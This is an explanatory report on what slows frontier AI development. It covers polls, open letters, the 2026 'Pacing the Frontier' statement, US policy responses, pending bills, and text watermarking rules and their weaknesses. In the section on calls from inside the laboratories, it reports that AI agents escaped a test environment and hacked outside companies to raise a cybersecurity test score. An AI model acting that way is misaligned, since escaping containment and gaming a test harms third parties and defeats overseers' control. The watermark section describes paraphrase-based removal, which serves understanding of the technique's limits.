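# What slows frontier AI: public alarm compared with binding constraints

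## What it means to slow frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are usually called "frontier developers" or "laboratories". According to polls, most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and some of the people who build it now want to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of that year.

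Whether anything has slowed frontier AI depends on what "slow" means. A county can refuse a building permit, a chip shortage can prolong a model's training, and a company can withhold a finished model. "AI was delayed" could describe any of these, though their consequences are very different.

### The stages of a frontier model

Frontier AI depends on data centres, the buildings that house the specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. The computing power of those chips is called "compute". GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, and gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. The biggest sites are not the slowest, since they go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

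The next stage is the training run, the computation that produces or improves a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two parts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, alternating between training and testing until it meets its specifications. Post-training takes less compute but a lot of human labour.

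The developer can then use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment can be temporary or permanent (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

After that, many models go to a few chosen partners (limited release) and then to customers in general (public release). The steps vary by company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, quotes Google as saying that a release may move from internal tests to trusted outside testers and then to a small portion of Google's users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment)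 and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Wide adoption comes last and is very uneven, so a model can be public for years in a place where hardly anyone uses it. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more at the start of 2026. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under 10%.

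A delay at one stage need not delay the others, because the stages depend on different inputs. Pre-training needs huge amounts of compute and data, so Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly sensitive to policies on either. Data labelling depends more on labour costs and contracting rules. Blocking a new data centre has little immediate effect on a developer whose existing data centres are still running, but it affects a model the developer hoped to train one to three years from now.

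The link between release and development is probably the weakest of all. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the period when OpenAI's staff had the model Astra and most customers did not. Sottiaux wrote that productivity jumped so much that the company brought some plans forward by six months. This is an executive's boast on social media, so the figure may be exaggerated, but it is plausible that OpenAI's development sped up while customers waited.

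In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that releasing a model takes work on safeguards, user interfaces and legal questions, which competes with the effort to build the next model. A laboratory that skips a release might therefore train its next model sooner. Patel adds that as progress speeds up, the same number of months between internal use and public release represents a larger gap in ability. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear view on what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research, half expected laboratories to keep them internal and 20% expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group.

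Development is not fully independent of release, because sales help pay for the next round of chips and training. A long enough release delay should therefore eventually slow development too.

### Signals and binding constraints

A *signal* is pressure that a developer can ignore without breaking a law, losing a supply or running out of money. A *binding constraint* is a limit enforced by law, supply or lack of money.

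A harsh review in the local paper is a signal to a restaurant owner, who may change the menu or ignore the review and can open the next day either way. A health inspector's closure order is a binding constraint because the restaurant has to stay closed even if the owner finds the order absurd.

Signals can still matter because they can become binding constraints. Enough bad reviews will empty a restaurant until the owner cannot pay the rent. In AI, the equivalent to look for is a protest that leads to a statute, or a fall in share prices that leaves a company unable to borrow.

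A real limit can also cause no delay, because another limit is tighter. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the time to build the shell of an American data centre at 18 to 24 months in most markets, and the average wait for power at four years. If construction and the wait for power begin on the same day, and a local campaign then holds up construction for a year, the shell is still ready within three years, so the campaign doesn't delay the opening. Some sites get power sooner. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that gas plants support some of the largest projects and can be built fairly quickly, which probably helps to explain how those sites open in under two years. The same campaign might delay one of those sites by the full year.

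The source of a pressure matters as well as its force. *Public alarm* is fear or opposition among the general public, as seen in polls, votes, protests and press coverage. *Official concern* is worry among government officials or experts. Either can exist without the other. An official who has read test results on a model's hacking ability may delay its release even though few members of the public have heard of it. Such a delay should not be credited to public opinion. A large majority of the public can also worry for years without any ministry acting.

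Companies may also act on alarm before it arrives. Patel suspects that laboratories may stop releasing their strongest models for fear of a public or government reaction, while continuing to use them internally. Fear of alarm would then delay public release without any rule, but it would not slow development. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this motive, since companies have little reason to admit it.

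### How to measure a delay

A delay is the difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened. The difference may be in timing (a model comes out in September instead of June), scale (a data centre draws one gigawatt instead of two) or access (twenty companies can use a model instead of everyone). What would otherwise have happened can only be estimated, and most disputes about delays are about that estimate.

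The simplest baseline is an announced plan. If a company promised a model for spring and delivered it in autumn, it arrived six months late. But plans are often too optimistic, and ordinary engineering trouble can also delay a release. Companies also drop plans altogether. Epoch AI raises this risk about data-centre builders' plans to switch to other power supplies later.

Delays caused by court rulings or licence refusals can be measured more precisely, because both the order and its reversal are dated. But the dates don't show whether the model was otherwise ready for release. If a 30-day order blocks a model that needed 20 more days of testing, and the testing continues, the order delays release by ten days.

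Only an AI company knows its own schedule, which makes its explanations for delays valuable but also suspect. It may blame a regulator for a product that would have been late anyway, or say it is being cautious when it is short of chips. An explanation deserves more weight when it embarrasses the company.

The best way to check whether something has slowed frontier AI is usually to compare what it affected with something it didn't. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, compares access in the EU and the UK with access in the US for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Because each comparison involves the same model and company, it excludes delays that affect all these markets equally. It does not establish the cause of the remaining delays, since a company may also hold a product back from a market because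 it lacks compute or does not yet support the language. GovAI worked from public sources and describes its attributions as tentative. Comparisons between rival companies are even less reliable, because no two companies are alike and a setback for one may help another.

A trend line can also serve as a baseline, but only for long delays. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of model ability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. The margin of error for one model, GPT-5.5, spans about 10 points (roughly 156 to 166), so a delay that short would be too small to detect.

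Outsiders can also see some stages better than others. Data centres are large and outdoors, so Epoch AI can date their progress from satellite images, permits and company statements. But clouds can hide a site, and companies differ in what they mean by "operational". Epoch assumes by default that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so a delay of a few weeks during fitting-out could easily go unnoticed. Training and internal deployment are much harder to observe. Epoch notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. When an announcement comes late, outsiders usually cannot tell whether training overran or the company waited to announce a finished model.

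### Why one developer's delay may not slow the field

Three imaginary rivals, A, B and C, are on course to build equally capable models in weeks 20, 22 and 25. The table shows the result if one or all of them stop for six weeks.

| Who stops | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | First model arrives | Delay to the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | week 20 | week 22 | week 25 | week 20 | none |
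| A only | week 26 | week 22 | week 25 | week 22 | 2 weeks |
| B only | week 20 | week 28 | week 25 | week 20 | none |
| All three | week 26 | week 28 | week 31 | week 26 | 6 weeks |

A's stop delays A by six weeks but the field by only two, because B reaches the same point in week 22. When only the leader stops, the field's delay is the length of the stop or the leader's head start, whichever is shorter.

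GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from the same data, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a typical leader stopped for six weeks, it could delay the field by most of that time, but a six-month stop would delay it by little more than seven weeks. These estimates are rough because the data cover public releases and not the models that laboratories have in-house. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind, with an average lag of four months in 2026 according to Epoch AI.

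In an early example, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November over fears of misuse. By then, alternatives were already available, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

The table assumes that rivals work independently, which isn't quite true. Followers can train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, by leaving them weaker models to distil from and less to steal. If so, a stop by the leader delays the field more than the table suggests. But chips that A fails to get may go to B, which then finishes earlier. Either way, a limit on every developer at once slows the field far more than a limit on one, which is one reason Amodei wants industry-wide coordination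 on pace and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), speed limits in law.

### Four questions for each case

Any claim that something slowed frontier AI has to answer four questions.

1. **What slowed down?** The answer should name a stage and a developer. "Anthropic's public release" is an answer; "AI" is not.
2. **For how long?** This needs a baseline as well as a date, and zero is a possible result. The figure for one developer may differ from the figure for the field.
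3. **Who could enforce it?** It might be a court, a ministry, a chip supplier or a lender. If nobody could, the pressure was a signal. A developer's own safety policy is an awkward case, because the company that is supposed to obey the policy can also rewrite it.
4. **Did public alarm cause it?** The test is whether the delay would have happened anyway. It is not enough that people were worried at the time, because lately they nearly always are. Better evidence would be a traceable path from the alarm to the decision, such as a council that votes down a permit after a crowded hearing, or a minister who cites constituents' letters.

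## Polls, open letters and press coverage

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No government did, so the letter expressed concern but did not bind the laboratories.

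Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the open letter calling for a pause, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Much of the press led with another signatory, Elon Musk. The Verge's report, which survives in techyes' copy, *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, named Musk but none of the researchers in its headline.

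The laboratories kept developing new models. Google announced in May 2023, well within the six months, that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it that December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing, and it had released a chatbot by November.

The best estimate of the delay caused by the 2023 letter is zero for OpenAI as well as for its rivals, though OpenAI is a harder case. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which resembles the pause the signatories wanted. But Altman was correcting an early version of the letter, which had claimed that GPT-5 was already in training, and OpenAI had probably planned to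 wait anyway.

Some of those who ignored the letter now argue that it came too early. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's conduct in 2023, but it also means that by 2026 the same executives had lost their main reason for refusing.

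### What the polls asked

By 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls in which the share ranged from 55% to 77%, depending on the question.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
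| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% slow down or stop |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
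| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The margins of error run from 2.5 to 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the 22-point gap between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, which were about a week apart. The wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac let respondents choose to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes slowing sound temporary and sensible. CBS attached no such condition, and 37% of its respondents preferred the current pace and 12% a full stop, compared with 14% and 30% of Quinnipiac's. Many Americans seem to want a safety check more than slower progress for its own sake.

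The polls also covered different things. Fox asked about the *use* of AI, which could mean chatbots in schools. AP-NORC (a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC) asked about the technology in general. Only Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", the closest wording to frontier models. None of the pollsters asked about training runs separately from public release.

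Alarm was already this high before the summer. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. YouGov (2026) found 71% in mid-May and the same figure in October, after a summer of AI hacking incidents and dire warnings. The October poll sampled only registered voters, so the comparison is loose, but there is little sign of a surge.

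The gap between the parties widened from five points to 23 within months. Around the start of June, YouGov found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had "seized on" President Trump's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterm campaign, which may explain the widening. This matters for anyone hoping to turn the polls into law, because a cause identified with one party loses votes in the other.

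### Holding an opinion and voting on it

It is easy to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, but politicians need to know whether people will change their vote over it, and for years voters would not. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an online essay from before the 2026 elections, cites Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing America. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents named anything to do with computers or advancing technology.

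That had changed by November 2026, when 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so the figure combines people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with people who fear higher electricity bills. A member of Congress could satisfy the second group without restricting AI training.

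Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a poll that Fox News released in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development over racing to stay ahead of countries like China, but no overseer had the support of even a third: 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### The call from inside the laboratories

The loudest warnings of 2026 came from people who build frontier models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said it had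 forced the company to pause training and that the industry might have to pace development.

On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

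The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 names on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a tally in which signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so these percentages are approximate. The list had no signatures from xAI.

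The 2023 signatories wanted an immediate halt, while the 2026 signatories wanted the ability to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the 2026 signatories, said, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the experts in Nolan's report, a company that slows alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, with some way to verify compliance.

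The main objection to the statement is that it was easy to sign because it asked for so little. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development to stop, compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapse. He argued that the authorities would close such a bridge, and that nobody would begin a joint statement about it with the better commutes it might bring. Thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right. The statement is good evidence of what laboratory staff believe, but it could not have delayed a model even if the US government had immediately agreed to it in full.

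### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X (Huamani, 2026). Coxon accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and Nolan (2026) quoted Coxon in the headline *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. By the next day the post had over 115 million views. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any shares in the company would have vested. This made the warning difficult to dismiss as marketing, which is how people usually respond when AI companies call their own products dangerous. Coxon then told the BBC that at the current rate of progress there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future, according to TechRadar's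 *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. He set out a three-step plan and argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to make models safer.

1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once.
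2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, including waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Governments make agreements with rivals such as China. Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* lists these from the easiest to the hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a speed limit on self-improving AI, and last a limit on the overall rate of development.

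A company could take only the first step alone, and evaluators with badges do not by themselves slow AI development. Only the second and third steps would slow it, and both depended on governments.

Other executives agreed quickly. Altman wrote that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that safety work need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the idea of independent auditors. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported that Altman also ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI that year, calling it "ill-advised" given the safety concerns.

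Critics made two main objections. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies that feared superintelligence needed the government's help not to build it. The signatories reply that a company stopping alone achieves little, and the short leads at the frontier support this. But that answers only part of Sacks's question, since a company can still reduce the danger from its own models by stopping. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few dominant firms were asking permission to write the rules for everyone else, and called them a cartel. Gomez has an interest in saying so because he competes with those firms, but antitrust law is meant to prevent market leaders from agreeing to limit output.

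The US and China, the two governments that mattered most, rejected the proposal within days of each other. Washington rejected it because it might help China. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". To Beijing, the proposal seemed designed to hold China back. China's foreign ministry took offence at the essay's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fearmongering" and said that confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

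### What was binding by December

The first official response was a one-page accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to receive the reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply.

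Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves room for later laws, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026), but hours before announcing it Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The same article quotes him on going further: "Why would I want to do anything?" The week before the announcement, the US and China had also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. It may be useful in a crisis, but it places no limit on training or release.

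Congress did not act before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) appeared three days after Amodei's essay. A day later, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". At the end of the month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) identified only one measure that Congress might plausibly pass in time, a weak one about electricity costs.

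In November the Democrats won both chambers, and several bills would create real limits if they passed:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.
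- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

The first of these is the most relevant to frontier development, because it covers internal deployment as well as public release. But it is poor evidence that the September alarm had much effect, because Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation.

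None of the three had become law by December. Congress had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead while there is still no comprehensive federal legislation.

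The new Congress will have more supporters of regulation, but the president will be the same. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes. That much Republican support is conceivable, since more than half of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, but Congress is a long way from passing a law in early 2027.

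Governments took some binding action in 2026 for reasons other than public alarm. In early summer, before the July statement and Coxon's post, Washington held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI for weeks because officials worried about what those models could do. In November, amid a spying scandal at Nvidia, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to close a loophole that Chinese developers were using. The strongest state laws on frontier AI were also in place before Coxon resigned. On 3 September, their sponsors issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which cited the conduct of the AI agents themselves as the warning.

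### Faster all the same

Any slowdown caused by public alarm should show up in the laboratories' rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used internal company data to estimate Anthropic's rate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research.

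The November estimate deserves some weight because METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reporting before. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that revealed little about the risk. But the estimate covers only one company, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

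The estimate is also a limited test of the September calls, because it describes October, only a month after Amodei's essay, when any slowdown would hardly have had time to appear. It also does not show how fast Anthropic would have gone if nobody had been worried. It is much better evidence about the period between the 2023 letter and the autumn of 2026, when progress at one of the leading laboratories sped up while open letters and lopsided polls accumulated.

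An AI developer can pause work and still make more progress that year than the year before. Suppose its models improve at twice the old rate, but it stops all work for two months. In the other ten months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 20. The pause would delay progress compared with working all year, but the year would still look like the fastest so far.

### Three ways that hostile opinion might work

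The opposing view is that public alarm slows frontier AI indirectly. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* proposes three mechanisms, and the events of 2026 are a fair test of each.

First, people with leverage find it easier to use when they expect public support. The essay cites the campaigning journalism that helped Theodore Roosevelt break up the American trusts, and argues that whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden drew encouragement from the public mood. Coxon fits this pattern well. The researcher gave up shares to warn the public and found an enormous audience, and within a week the heads of rival companies were endorsing a slowdown.

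The order of events makes Coxon's influence look larger than it probably was. Altman had talked about pacing in July, and Amodei had signed the July statement. Amodei attributed the change of mind to early signs of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face breach. Coxon may have brought the essay forward by days or weeks, but Amodei would probably have spoken out anyway. Not all staff felt free to speak publicly, either. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

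The second mechanism is lip service. Companies say what the public wants to hear, which makes it awkward to do the opposite later. The essay's example is oil companies, which spent millions on green advertising that changed little at first but gave activists and investors something to hold them to. ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risk in 2018, after years of pressure from investors.

The White House accord is a clear case of public alarm leading to a decision. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology. On the same day, Altman said on CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which included sometimes not training a model, because it had to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". This is the best direct evidence that public alarm affected a laboratory's schedule.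 However, it is one remark in a television interview, and OpenAI had stronger reasons for caution after its own agents had hacked other companies.

It is too early to say whether companies will be held to their words. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described outside auditing as voluntary and under company control until companies make their commitments firm and public. Oil companies took decades to move from slogans to disclosures, and they continued drilling after making them.

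Friction, the third mechanism, is the most promising and has the clearest limits. The essay argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them. Opposition stopped the Keystone XL oil pipeline and the repeal of Barack Obama's health-care law. The threat of hostile officials may also make a company more careful, even if every proposal fails.

Unlike the Keystone XL pipeline, a training run doesn't need a permit. In the US, training a more powerful model is legal unless a law prohibits it, so the public would have to get a new law passed to stop it. The political inertia that makes an existing health-care law hard to repeal also protects the laboratories. Public opposition should therefore be most effective where a developer needs approval, as with a local building permit for a data centre, and least effective on training, which mostly requires no approval.

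Alarm can also backfire, as the essay concedes. It may push companies into cosmetic safety work or strengthen the argument that America must race China. At the height of the calls for a slowdown, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, although he had opposed restrictions long before those calls.

### Separating the coverage from the event

The effect of press coverage is harder to assess than that of polls or letters, because the same event usually causes both the coverage and the official response. After the Hugging Face breach, newspapers wrote about rogue agents, and legislators drafted bills about them. The legislators may have been reacting to the coverage or to the breach itself.

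Economists have found ways around this problem elsewhere. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened while other news was plentiful, for instance during the Olympic Games, than when it happened in a quieter week. The Olympics do not affect how deadly a disaster is, so the difference must come largely from the coverage.

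This shows that news coverage can change what a government does, at least when an official can approve the response quickly and few people object. A law to slow AI would meet organised opposition from the president and some of the richest companies in the world, so coverage could have a much weaker effect on legislation. An effect on release dates would be even harder to detect, because companies usually keep their original schedules secret.

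Coxon's resignation comes closest to a natural comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that much the same warning had been given before but had reached far fewer people. If coverage alone could produce a binding limit, this was a good opportunity, but by 4 December it had not produced one in federal law. But three months is a short time for Congress, and an election took up most of it. A better test would compare several AI incidents of similar severity, some of which happened to break on days when other news filled the front pages.

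## Watermark rules and disclosure laws

Congress had not limited frontier AI by December 2026, but China, the European Union and several American states had passed laws regulating the companies that build it. Some require developers to mark what their models produce, and others require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws are binding, but a company can usually comply without changing when it trains or releases a model.

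### How marks work and what removes them

A *visible label* is a logo or line of text on an image or video, or a spoken notice in a recording. Anyone can see or hear it without special tools, but can also crop or cut it out.

A *metadata label* is a note stored in the file alongside the content, like the time and place a phone records with a photograph. The main standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature that lets a reader check who wrote the note and whether anyone has altered it. The signature doesn't prevent the note from being deleted, and OpenAI lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove it.

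A *watermark* is part of the content itself. It is a faint pattern in an image's pixels or a recording's sound waves, or a pattern in a text's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from several plausible candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermarking model makes this draw using a number computed from a secret key and the preceding few words, instead of an ordinary random number.

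Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe the steps:

1. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a score that looks random.
3. The candidates meet in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each round, and the model writes the winner.
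4. To test a passage, a detector with the same key recalculates every token's score and takes the average, which tends to be higher in watermarked text.

An average over a few tokens is noisy, so short passages are hard to test. The watermark is also weak where only one word will do, as in a sum or a line of code. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*, the detector for OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, finds about 95% of 400-token passages but only 80% of 200-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cuts detection from 92% to 66%, and changing 25% of the words cuts it to 17%.

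Better engineering can't fully prevent watermark removal. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that strong watermarking is impossible against someone who adapts their edits to remove it. Nemecek and colleagues cite a similar result, which assumes that the attacker can produce rewrites and judge which are as good as the original. Anyone with a second language model can do roughly that.

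### What marking costs a developer

Watermarking needs very little computing power. Anthropic reports that it adds no tokens, barely affects speed and leaves the price unchanged.

Users worried more about quality, especially in code. Nemecek and colleagues tested this with the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open questions with the watermark, without it, and without it again from a different random starting point. The watermark affected prose no more than changing the starting point did.

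The models also wrote solutions to 364 programming problems. Gemma's code passed its tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a small but real loss. The detector could barely tell marked code from unmarked, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Weak detection is therefore a likelier problem than the ruined code programmers feared. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison on Claude, because the company has not released matching outputs with and without the mark.

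The commercial drawbacks of watermarking may be greater than the technical ones. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Within a week, a tool that claimed to remove the mark collected over ten thousand stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided against using it, partly because it was easy to remove and would burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to write.

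### China's labelling measures

China has the most comprehensive rules on paper. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a hidden label in the metadata of every AI-generated file and a visible label where the content might confuse the public.

The duties extend well beyond the developer. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, by the research group Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL, 2026), describes how app stores check that AI apps comply, platforms detect and label what their users upload, and users declare their own AI content. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina has made this exemption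 a paid feature.

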